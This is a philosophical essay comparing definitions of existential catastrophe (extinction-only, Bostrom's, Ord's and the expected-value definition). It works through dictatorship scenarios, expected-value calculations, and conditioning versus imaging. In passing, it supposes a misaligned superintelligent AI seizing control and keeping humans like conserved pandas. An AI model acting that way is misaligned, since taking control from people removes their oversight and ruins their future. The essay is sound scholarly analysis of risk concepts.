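# How the Meaning of Existential Risk Depends on Values, and the Expected-Value Definition

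## The definitions in use and the theories of value behind them

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity or ruins its future beyond repair, and an existential risk is the chance of such an event. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Many writers define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's potential, meaning what humanity or its successors could still achieve.

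Whether an event destroys humanity's potential depends on what that potential is for. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) describes a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and the machines have no conscious experience. Such a future might be very wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters will say that humanity's potential is gone. Someone who values knowledge or achievement for its own sake, whether or not anyone experiences it, could agree on all the facts and say that the machines are fulfilling that potential. A claim that an event would destroy humanity's potential therefore relies on someone's idea of a good future, and whose idea it is depends partly on which of the four common definitions the speaker has in mind.

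### Four definitions

The narrowest definition covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, state it (without adopting it) as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines it to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which better captures what people worry about. The extinction has to be premature because humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe. Replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience need not be a loss, and an empty Earth would not matter much if people were living equally well on other planets.

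Bostrom defines existential risk and leaves the reader to infer what an existential catastrophe is. An existential risk, for him, threatens intelligent life that began on Earth in one of two ways. It could cause that life's premature extinction, or it could permanently and drastically destroy "its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the stage at which productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even if it is relatively benign on some theory of value. The second half of the definition requires a judgement about what is "desirable", as Bostrom accepts. He divides existential risks into four classes and specifies two of them, human extinction and permanent stagnation (humanity survives but never reaches maturity), by purely descriptive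 criteria. The other two are flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but secures only a small part of the value it could have had, and subsequent ruination, in which it starts well but then permanently loses its prospects. Applying these two requires some view of what is valuable.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adopts Bostrom's wording and adds that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. A misaligned superintelligent AI could cause such a catastrophe without extinction if it took control, created a future of almost no value, and conserved *Homo sapiens* much as people now conserve giant pandas. Extinction would not be a catastrophe if worthy successors replaced humans.

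The third and shortest definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents it alongside Bostrom's. Ord does not mention extinction separately because, as Greaves explains, an extinct humanity has no potential left. His "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to, and what humanity achieves includes its effects on animals and the environment, as the passages in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* show. The destruction need not be total, but "very little remains" afterwards. Convergence Analysis would class an event that destroyed a third of humanity's potential, for example, as a trajectory change (a lasting change in how good the future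 is), not an existential catastrophe. Ord also describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", but he deliberately does not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines potential.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed the fourth definition, called here the expected-value definition, because they thought that potential can shrink by degrees. On their definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Greaves adds "of the future of humanity" to exclude value such as the pleasures of a remote alien civilisation, which would continue whatever happened here.

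None of the last three definitions contains a theory of the good, though each needs one, and Bostrom describes what is needed slightly differently from Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Bostrom wants an "ethically warranted" assignment of value, as opposed to the preferences of some particular agent. On that reading, a person could know all the facts about an event and still be wrong to call it a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe value as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they take Bostrom's "desirable" to work in the same way. Taken literally, though, their phrase makes whether an event is a catastrophe depend on who "we" are.

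Confusing the definitions also leads to errors outside philosophy. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the speaker uses "extinction" to mean the complete loss of the human species and gives Ord's figure of 1 in 6 over the coming century as the odds of "such a catastrophe". Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, so by his estimates the probability of extinction alone must be lower.

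### A scale, and expected value

To make cases comparable, the worked examples from here on give near-term painless extinction a value of 0 and a long, thriving future a value of 100, except where a source uses its own scale. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define how much a future is worth. Applied to the present scale, this method gives a future the value 50 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the thriving future or extinction, and 20 if it is as good as a one-in-five chance of the thriving future and a four-in-five chance of extinction. The paper's own scale runs from extinction to the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well (at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go). That is a far higher standard than the thriving future, so a future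 worth 100 on the present scale might be worth very little on the paper's. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that some reasonable moral views do not allow value to be quantified, though a wide variety do, including some that are not consequentialist.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of the thriving future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. The expected value of its future is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If a war then raises the chance of extinction to 70 per cent, expected value falls to 30, a loss of 62.5 per cent. Whether the war is an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition depends on what counts as a "large fraction". Greaves suggests that one might set the threshold at 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The war is an existential catastrophe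 at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Greaves regards the vagueness of the definition as a merit, since the concept itself is vague.

The 62.5 per cent does not depend on placing extinction at zero, provided that the value of humanity's future is understood as Greaves understands it, as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. If extinction is placed at 500 and the thriving future at 1,500, expected value is 1,300 before the war and 800 after it, a drop of 500. The value at stake before the war was 1,300 − 500 = 800, so the loss is again 62.5 per cent. The scale does assume that the thriving future is better than extinction, which is not true on every theory of value (the section on painless extinction takes this up). Greaves makes a similar assumption when she uses premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe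 must be, and she says that anyone who rejects it would need a different benchmark.

### Ex ante and ex post

A judgement is ex ante if it rests on the prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post if it rests on how things turn out. Suppose a new disease has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of fizzling out, after which the thriving future follows. Once the outbreak has begun, the future is worth 10 ex ante. If the disease fizzles out, the future is worth 100 ex post and the outbreak has done almost no harm, but it was still worth almost any effort to avoid.

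The two judgements can also differ in the other direction. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. Small acts like this affect which people are born, and in her example the result, a century later, is a permanent totalitarian takeover. If the future would otherwise have been worth 100 and is now worth 5, the help reduced the future's value by 95 ex post. There was no expected loss ex ante, because nobody could have foreseen the connection and leaving the person on the kerb was just as likely to end in disaster.

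If existential catastrophes were defined ex post, an act of ordinary kindness, such as helping someone cross a road, could count as one. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong, since it does not follow that anyone should spend resources on preventing people from crossing roads. A natural reply is that the help only caused a catastrophe, because the loss was not part of the event itself, whereas the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, but Greaves thinks this reply excludes too much. Most of what is lost in an early extinction or a permanent tyranny lies in the long future afterwards, so a rule that counted only losses within the event would exclude the cases the concept is meant to cover. Requiring the loss to be predictable would exclude the road crossing, but that requirement is already close to an ex ante definition, such as the expected-value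 one.

Existential *risk* is an ex ante notion on any of these definitions, since a risk is a matter of probability. The definitions differ in the kind of probability involved. Bostrom means the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. He compares humanity's position to standing at the mouth of a cave. If nobody can tell whether a hungry lion lives there, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for the decision to enter, even if it is empty. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. The choice between the two determines how to classify a dictatorship whose permanence is secret.

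### Theories of what makes an outcome better

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It is only part of a morality because it leaves open what anyone ought to do about the ranking. Much of the disagreement over existential risk depends on population axiology, the part that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, ever live.

A small example brings out the main theories. In the outcome Roomy, ten people live, each with a lifetime welfare of 10. In Crowded the same ten people live together with forty others, and all fifty have a welfare of 3. (These figures measure how well individual lives go and have nothing to do with the scale from 0 to 100.)

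On the total view, or totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Crowded is therefore better, because its total welfare is 150 and the alternative's is 100.

On the average view, what matters is welfare per person. Roomy is better, by 10 to 3.

On a critical-level view, an extra life improves a population if and only if its welfare exceeds some fixed level (*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*). If that level is 2 and each life contributes only its welfare above the level, Roomy is better, with a total of 80 (ten lives contributing 8 each) against 50 (fifty lives contributing 1 each).

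On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. Versions of the view differ on how to treat people whose existence depends on which outcome occurs. The version in *Population Ethics* denies that there is any non-instrumental reason to add happy lives to the world. On that version, Roomy is better because the original ten people are worse off in Crowded, and adding the forty newcomers gives no reason to prefer Crowded.

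Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, separate the additive theories on this list from the non-additive ones. On the total and critical-level views, each life makes its own contribution and the value of the world is the sum. On the average view, whether adding a life at welfare 3 makes the world better depends on everyone else's welfare, including that of people long dead. Each theory faces serious objections, and Greaves, in *Population axiology*, reports impossibility theorems showing that no axiology can satisfy every requirement on certain lists of intuitively compelling ones. Identifying the correct axiology before defining existential catastrophe might therefore take a long time.

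Bostrom assumes for simplicity that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. This is very close to totalism. He says that one could relax these assumptions. The wording of his definition doesn't rely on them, but his calculations of how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy depend on them.

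Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect all the definitions to agree on most events. For example, an asteroid that sterilised the Earth next year would be an existential catastrophe under each of the four. Each section below covers one case where the definitions, or the theories of value behind them, give different answers. It changes the definition or the theory while keeping the facts of the case fixed as far as possible.

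## A dictatorship that might one day fall

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach the expected-value definition by asking what the older definitions imply about two dictatorships. In the first, Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, so there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies.

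If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe in Example A is the eruption. This seems thousands of years too late. The eruption was bad, but humanity had already lost most of what it could lose when the regime became secure, and after that something was eventually going to kill everyone. If there were no eruption and the regime lasted until the universe could no longer support life, extinction would not be premature, so even on Greaves's refined version of the definition there would be no existential catastrophe at all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that the term should cover entry into the regime. They still like the simple extinction-only definition for its clarity, and they advise people who mean extinction to speak of "extinction risks".

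Bostrom's definition deals well with Example A. An inescapable regime permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for desirable development when it takes over. In a note, he suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might strengthen a regime's hold on power until nobody could overthrow it.

In Example B a totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but this time humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, and both answers are odd. If it is not one, the term excludes something that people should try to prevent for the same reasons as the regime in Example A. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to the assumption that potential is either intact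 or gone. The takeover in Example B greatly reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

### What "permanent" could mean

One possible reply draws on Bostrom's paper. He writes that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities lying unused, would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". On this reading, the takeover in Example B is a catastrophe only if nobody ever reverses it, and people living under the regime can't yet know whether a catastrophe has happened. This position is consistent, but it judges the takeover by its eventual outcome. The reasons for preventing the takeover are the same whether or not the rebels eventually get lucky, so a concept meant to guide prevention should arguably classify both cases the same way.

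Elsewhere Bostrom uses a weaker standard, under which humanity's future is flawed "irremediably" if it "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right". An overthrow with only a remote chance of success may not be feasible, in which case the takeover in Example B counts as a catastrophe from the start. But if the rebels then succeed, they have done something that was not feasible. It is also unclear how unlikely an overthrow must be to count as infeasible, and any answer would be a probability threshold.

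Bostrom's definition is of existential risk, and a regime that will almost certainly last does threaten a permanent loss, whatever happens afterwards. But a risk is the chance of some event, and Example B raises the question of which event. If the event is the takeover, we get the same two odd answers again. If it is the permanent loss, nobody can say it has happened until the last chance of escape has gone.

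Strictly permanent dictatorships are probably rare. Bostrom argues that the longer the period considered, the more likely a plateau in humanity's development is to end, in either a breakthrough or a collapse. The same reasoning applies to a regime. If every year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a successful rebellion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone, the regime is certain to end eventually, and the chance that it ends in rebellion is about 1 per cent. With figures like these, Example B is the normal case and Example A is an idealisation.

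Ord's definition allows for this. Convergence Analysis quotes him as counting cases "where there remains some remote chance of recovery" as destruction of potential, and he leaves the thresholds vague. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, doubts that such a line is very useful. If "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is improbable, there is little reason to treat unrecoverable states as different in kind from recoverable ones. On some pessimistic estimates of present dangers, humanity might already be in an unrecoverable state. Arepo concludes that people setting priorities have to estimate expected value anyway.

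The expected-value definition avoids the second of these worries because it classifies events by how much they take away, while "unrecoverable" describes a state in which little is left. If humanity has only ever had a 2 per cent chance of thriving, that low chance is not itself a catastrophe, but losing most of it would be. The first worry remains, because someone still has to decide how much counts as "most".

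### The takeover in numbers

Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a world dictatorship and otherwise thrives. The dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, after which humanity thrives. If it survives, the future is worth no more than extinction. If we score the future after an overthrow at 100, on the scale from 0 (immediate painless extinction) to 100 (the thriving future), we ignore the years lost under the regime. Bostrom would probably not object, since he counts a delay of several million years as "brief" compared with the billions of years in which a mature civilisation could use its resources.

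Before anyone knows whether the takeover will happen, the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (0.01 × 100) = 90.1. Once it has happened, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The takeover therefore reduces expected value by 89.1 points, or 98.9 per cent, which makes it an existential catastrophe on any reasonable reading of "a large fraction". It still counts as one if the rebels later succeed, because their success is a separate event that raises expected value again.

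If the regime then finds and removes the one weakness that the rebels could have used, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the value that remained after the takeover is lost. The loss is only 1 point, compared with 89.1 in the first catastrophe.

The second verdict depends on how bad life under the regime is. Suppose a future spent entirely under the dictatorship is worth 5 instead of 0, because people still have some happiness and some reason to go on living. Expected value after the takeover is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, and removing the chance of escape reduces it to 5, a loss of only 16 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of escape, removing that chance destroys more than half of the remaining value only if a future under the regime is worth less than about 1 point. The loss from the takeover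 itself is less sensitive to this assumption, and is still 93 per cent when the regime is worth 5.

The label "existential catastrophe" also does not indicate how much is at stake. Before the takeover, eliminating the danger of a dictatorship would raise expected value from 90.1 to 100, a gain of 9.9 points. Ensuring in advance that no dictatorship could close the escape route is worth at most 0.1 points, since the route matters only in the 10 per cent of cases with a dictatorship, and then only 1 time in 100. Both measures would prevent what counts as an existential catastrophe, but the first is worth at least 99 times as much as the second.

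### Three readings of potential

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are in terms of potential, so they could treat Example B in the same way if potential came in degrees. Greaves examines what potential would have to be. Her test case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", is a more specific version of Example B. The regime's structure and access to advanced technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe despite the escape hatch.

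On one reading, which Ord considers in a note, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can shrink but never grow, because a future that has become impossible cannot become possible again. Greaves gives the example of someone who stays home from a party and so may lose forever the future in which she spends her life with the soulmate she would have met there.

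If humanity's potential is the value of its best possible future, the takeover does not reduce it. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, because the rebels might still win. Potential falls only when the regime removes the last chance of escape, and then it falls by the full 100 points. Under the expected-value definition, by contrast, 89.1 points are lost in the takeover and only 1 when the last chance of escape is removed. If the concept of existential risk is meant to identify events that people have strong reason to prevent, the best-possible-future reading identifies the wrong event.

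Greaves also argues that nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity, so on this reading even extinction might leave humanity's potential unchanged. The natural response is to count only realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on how probable it is. If probability determines which futures count towards humanity's potential, there is no obvious reason why it should not also determine how much each one contributes.

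Ord's note also considers the expected value of the future on the assumption that humanity follows the best available course of action. This is closer to the ordinary sense of "potential". A talented student who never works has potential that isn't reflected in a forecast of her exam results. Greaves rejects this reading, since many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well. Assuming that it will act as well as possible removes permanent dictatorships from the calculation.

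The strength of this objection depends on whose good conduct the reading assumes. A commenter on Arepo's essay quotes Ord as saying that humanity's potential is what it can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human". That includes the dictators. If they too followed the best course of action, they would give up power the next day, so the takeover would leave humanity's potential at 100. A defender could instead assume ideal conduct only from the regime's subjects. If the best possible resistance would raise the chance of escape from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, potential after the takeover would be 3, and the takeover would count as a catastrophe, as it should. But before the takeover, the future dictators were ordinary members of humanity. The defender would need a principle for deciding whose behaviour to idealise and whose to predict, and would have to apply it before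 anyone knew who would seize power.

The remaining reading identifies potential with expected value. Greaves infers from the escape hatch example that some events are existential catastrophes because they shift a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. A measure of potential must therefore take probabilities into account, and orthodox decision theory does this by using expected value. She allows anyone who prefers another theory of choice under uncertainty to use its measure of prospects instead, which could change some verdicts. For example, if a theory treats very small chances as zero, an escape hatch with a one-in-a-billion chance of success is worth nothing, and closing it is not a catastrophe. Greaves concludes that definitions in terms of potential, properly understood, are equivalent to the expected-value definition, and that dropping the word "potential" from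 the official definition would be less confusing.

If potential is expected value, there is much less room for Convergence Analysis's distinction between an existential catastrophe and a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Suppose that humanity remains free but becomes so complacent that it has only a 5 per cent chance of building the thriving future, and that its future will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected value of its future is 5, and on Greaves's reading so is its potential, although no one is preventing it from doing better. Someone who thinks that the freedom to do better is what matters about potential will reject her conclusion, but would then find it hard to explain why a people under dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape has only a little potential and not all of it.

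Greaves's own preferred definition also requires the loss of expected value to be "permanent". She wants to exclude a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people in this century and everything then returns to normal. The suffering could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it would be over by 2200. The condition seems to bring back the difficulty with Example B, because a dictatorship that eventually falls has not caused a permanent loss. The difficulty disappears if permanence is also judged by prospects. When the regime takes over, the outlook becomes worse for every later period, including the very distant future, because the regime is so unlikely to have fallen by then. After the sadist's death, by contrast, the outlook for later periods is as good as it was before. On this reading, the takeover meets the condition even if the rebels succeed.

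### How large a fraction

The takeover reduces expected value by 98.9 per cent, so it passes both the 50 per cent and the 90 per cent thresholds that Greaves considers reasonable. The choice between them matters when escape is more likely. If the chance of a takeover is still 10 per cent and a lasting dictatorship is still worth 0, the takeover reduces expected value by at least 90 per cent only when the chance of escape is below about 9 per cent, and by at least half when it is below about 47 per cent. Many historical dictatorships have fallen, and an observer who thought that a world dictatorship had a 30 per cent chance of falling would call the takeover an existential catastrophe only at the 50 per cent threshold.

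A commenter on the online announcement of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper raised a different problem. If an improbable outcome is valuable enough, it can account for most of the expected value, and an event that rules it out will then count as a catastrophe even though it probably makes no difference to what happens. Suppose humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the thriving future, worth 100, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching something far better, worth 1,000,000. The expected value is about 1,100. An event that removes the small chance and makes the thriving future certain reduces it to 100, a loss of 91 per cent. The reply was that Bostrom has exactly this sort of case in mind, since much of the expected value of humanity's future may lie in a small chance of settling the galaxy. This reply is easier to accept for someone who already thinks that closing the narrow escape hatch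 is a catastrophe, because there too nearly all the expected value comes from an unlikely outcome.

Any threshold for single events also leaves out losses that build up over several events. Suppose ten successive events each destroy 20 per cent of the remaining expected value (this example comes from neither Greaves nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord). If humanity starts with 100, it has 80 after the first event, 64 after the second and about 11 after the tenth. None of the ten is an existential catastrophe, even at the 50 per cent threshold, but together they destroy 89 per cent of the value of the future. The first event alone destroys 20 points, twenty times the loss from closing the escape hatch.

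One response is to treat the ten events as a single slow catastrophe. Convergence Analysis argues that existential catastrophes can be slow-moving, and quotes Ord on climate change, where the catastrophe could be dated to the point when present actions all but lock in a distant disaster. But the sequence of ten losses has no such point. A definition could instead count a large fractional fall in expected value between two dates as a catastrophe, and Greaves considers one of this form. The ten events would then amount to a catastrophe over the whole period at the 50 per cent threshold, but would narrowly miss the 90 per cent threshold. The result would depend on the dates chosen, and over a long enough period many ordinary setbacks could add up to a catastrophe. Arepo proposes a model in which even the 2008 financial crisis carried some risk of premature extinction.

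This matters to anyone who reserves special effort for existential catastrophes, because that person would ignore each of the ten events in turn. Someone who decides what to prevent by adding up expected points is unaffected.

All these percentages are fractions of what humanity would lose by dying out immediately and painlessly, so they do not depend on where the scale has its zero. The extinction has to be immediate because the total would otherwise leave out some of humanity's future. It has to be painless so that the total measures the value of having a future without including the suffering of dying. If the imagined extinction were agonising enough to make the loss 10 points larger, the total at stake before the takeover would be 100.1 instead of 90.1. The takeover would then be a loss of 89 per cent, just below the higher threshold, even though the dictatorship was the same.

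With this baseline, extinction always destroys all the remaining value, however little there is, as long as the future was worth something. So in Example A, if the lives of people under the regime were even slightly better than nothing, the eruption that killed them was a second existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had introduced the example because they wanted to apply the term to the takeover and not to whatever event ended the regime. Their definition does apply to the takeover, but on Greaves's baseline it applies to the eruption as well. Measuring every loss against a fixed amount, such as the 90.1 points that humanity had at the beginning, would avoid this, but then no event after the takeover could be an existential catastrophe unless the rebels had first improved humanity's prospects. The extinction of everyone under the regime would count as a loss of about 1 per cent,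 even with the escape hatch still open.

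## A permanent dictatorship that nobody knows is permanent

The calculations for the dictatorship with an escape hatch assumed that everyone agreed on the chance of escape. Greaves drops this assumption in a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everybody. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent. Only the dictators' inner core knows this, so everyone else might rationally go on hoping for a recovery.

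Intuitively, the existential catastrophe is the takeover. If people later discover that the regime is permanent (Greaves calls this event D), they learn of a catastrophe but do not suffer a new one. The expected-value definition is hard to state in a way that counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe but not the discovery, because expected value depends on probabilities, and a rebel and a member of the inner core would judge the regime's prospects very differently.

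One way to avoid this problem is to define existential catastrophe without probabilities. On the ex post definition that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, rather than of its expected value. The takeover ruined the future, so it is a catastrophe whatever anyone believed at the time, while the discovery is not one because it did no further damage.

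The ex post definition has other drawbacks. People who had just lived through a takeover could never be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, since it might turn out to be short-lived, though in the escape-hatch case they could be about 99 per cent sure. This uncertainty is tolerable, because making a takeover less likely would still reduce existential risk. A more awkward result is that helping somebody across the road can count as an existential catastrophe.

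Greaves suggests tightening "brings about" to exclude the road crossing. The phrase might cover only predictable causal chains, but in Secret Lock-in the inner core could predict that the regime would last and the public could not, so we would have to ask whose predictions count. Or it might cover only robust chains, which small changes in the initial conditions would not have broken. This handles both cases without mentioning anyone's beliefs, but it has trouble with a regime that narrowly survives several rebellions and then lasts forever, because the chain from that takeover to the ruined future was fragile. Measuring robustness also means asking in how many slightly different versions of events the loss would still have followed, which is close to asking for a probability.

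### When beliefs change

The value of each possible future is fixed, so an event can change expected value only by changing the probabilities. These could be someone's credences, meaning their actual degrees of confidence, but Greaves mostly uses evidential probabilities. The evidential probability of a claim is how likely it is on a given body of evidence, which is roughly the credence a rational person with that evidence would have. Greaves assumes that there is a fact about this even when it is hard to work out. People have different evidence and gain more over time, so an evidential probability is always relative to an evaluator and a time. Greaves does not settle who the evaluator should be. It could be the speaker, or humanity as a whole at a given date.

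The obvious test based on these probabilities misses some catastrophes. It counts an event as a catastrophe if the evaluator's outlook is much worse afterwards than before. The test misses human extinction, the clearest case, because extinction leaves nobody to have an outlook. It also misses a permanent takeover whose victims always have good reason to think that recovery is near.

The definition also includes too much. If the public learns that the regime is permanent ten years after it takes over, the public's outlook collapses when the news arrives, so the news counts as the catastrophe. Credences make this worse because they need not respond to evidence at all. Greaves imagines someone who becomes massively more pessimistic about humanity's future after a bad day or a tingle in the little finger, and the definition would count either one as an existential catastrophe.

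Commenters raised the problem of bad news as soon as Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition online. One pointed out that if expected value reflected what people knew, finding a comet on course for Earth would itself be a catastrophic event to avoid. Another remarked that, by this logic, the way to keep expected value high is not to look into existential risks.

### Conditioning

Greaves proposes that the evaluator take her current probabilities and work out what they imply on the supposition that the event occurs, instead of tracking how her beliefs change over time. This makes extinction easy to handle, because she can suppose it while she is still alive.

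The most familiar way to do this is conditioning, which means discarding every possibility in which the event does not occur and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. With conditioning, an event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to an evaluator and a time, if and only if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | X)])

Here V is the value of a possible future, and p is the evaluator's evidential probabilities at that time. E[V, p] is the expected value of V under those probabilities, and p(· | C) is what p becomes after conditioning on C. X is the proposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore everything that humanity's future is worth, and α is the threshold fraction, such as 50 or 90 per cent. (The inequality assumes that this bracket is positive. The section on futures that contain more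 suffering than good deals with the case where it isn't.)

Suppose that in Secret Lock-in the public's evidence makes it 20 per cent likely that the regime is permanent. A future under a permanent regime is worth 5, and any other future is worth 100. The expected value of the future is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 100 = 81. Since extinction is worth 0, the bracket on the right is also 81.

To condition on D, we need to know how strongly the evidence points to a permanent regime. Suppose compelling evidence of permanence, such as leaked plans of the control system, would appear in 10 per cent of cases where the regime is permanent, and forged or mistaken evidence of the same kind would appear in 1 in 10,000 cases where it is not. The probability that the regime is permanent and the evidence appears is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that it is not permanent and the evidence appears is 0.8 ×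 0.0001 = 0.00008. Given the evidence, the regime is therefore 99.6 per cent likely to be permanent, and expected value is about 5.4. The loss is 75.6 points out of 81, or 93 per cent, which passes both thresholds, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves thinks one could accept this verdict, since it need not lead anyone to misuse resources. People plausibly couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. In the example, an inquiry certain to settle the matter would have a 20 per cent chance of reducing expected value to 5 and an 80 per cent chance of raising it to 100. The average is 81, the same as the expected value before the inquiry, so avoiding the inquiry gains nothing.

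This defence works for someone who judges options by expected value, but not for someone who tries to minimise the probability of existential catastrophes. For that person, the inquiry creates a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and leaving the question alone creates none. The possible good news doesn't compensate, because it would prevent no catastrophe. People who use the label to set priorities therefore have a practical reason to want a definition on which D is not a catastrophe. Greaves has a more modest reason, which is that she would prefer to be able to say that D is evidence of a catastrophe without being one.

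### Newcomb's problem and imaging

The difficulty with D has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick brought to wide attention in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

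If you condition on your choice, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Many philosophers nonetheless think you should take both. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that, so taking both always leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one. Taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Similarly, finding compelling evidence that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent.

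People who favour taking both boxes need a way to suppose that they take one box without treating it as a clue about what the predictor did, and counterfactual imaging is one such method. Like conditioning, it turns one set of probabilities into another in which the supposed event is certain. Conditioning discards the possibilities in which the event does not occur, whereas imaging moves the probability of each one to the possibilities that might have come about if the event had happened there, in proportion to their chances. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident that the opaque box is full. When you image on taking both boxes, the probability that the box is full and you take only that one moves to the possibility that the box is full and you take both. The probability that the box is full stays at 50 per cent either way, so taking both is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000.

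Imaging must not use what philosophers call backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from an effect to its usual cause. An example is "if the fire alarm were ringing, there would be a fire." In the sort of counterfactual that imaging uses, setting off the alarm in a building that isn't burning produces a noise and no fire. Similarly, in Secret Lock-in, if people found compelling evidence of permanence in a case where the regime could in fact fall, the evidence would be misleading and the regime could still fall. Greaves warns that it is backtracking to think that if people found such evidence, the regime would probably be permanent.

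The table applies conditioning and imaging to the example, using the probabilities from the previous calculation. For both operations, the supposed event is that compelling evidence of permanence comes to light.

| Possibility | Value of the future | Probability now | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime permanent, evidence found | 5 | 2% | 99.6% | 20% |
| Regime permanent, no evidence found | 5 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
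| Regime not permanent, misleading evidence found | 100 | 0.008% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Regime not permanent, no evidence found | 100 | 79.992% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 81 | 5.4 | 81 |

Greaves's second version of the definition replaces conditioning with imaging throughout the inequality. The left-hand side is then 81 − 81 = 0, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Imaging measures how much difference the event would make. It does not forecast what people will believe if the evidence turns up, and the 80 per cent in the last column would be absurd as such a forecast.

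Greaves's result depends on how we describe the discovery, D. She introduces D as humanity's discovery that the lock-in has occurred, but when she applies imaging, D is the discovery of compelling evidence for it. People can only discover what is true, so on the first description the regime is permanent in every possibility in which D occurs. Any operation that makes D certain must then make permanence certain, and expected value falls to 5 under imaging too. To get the verdict she wants, Greaves needs the second description, on which the evidence might be misleading.

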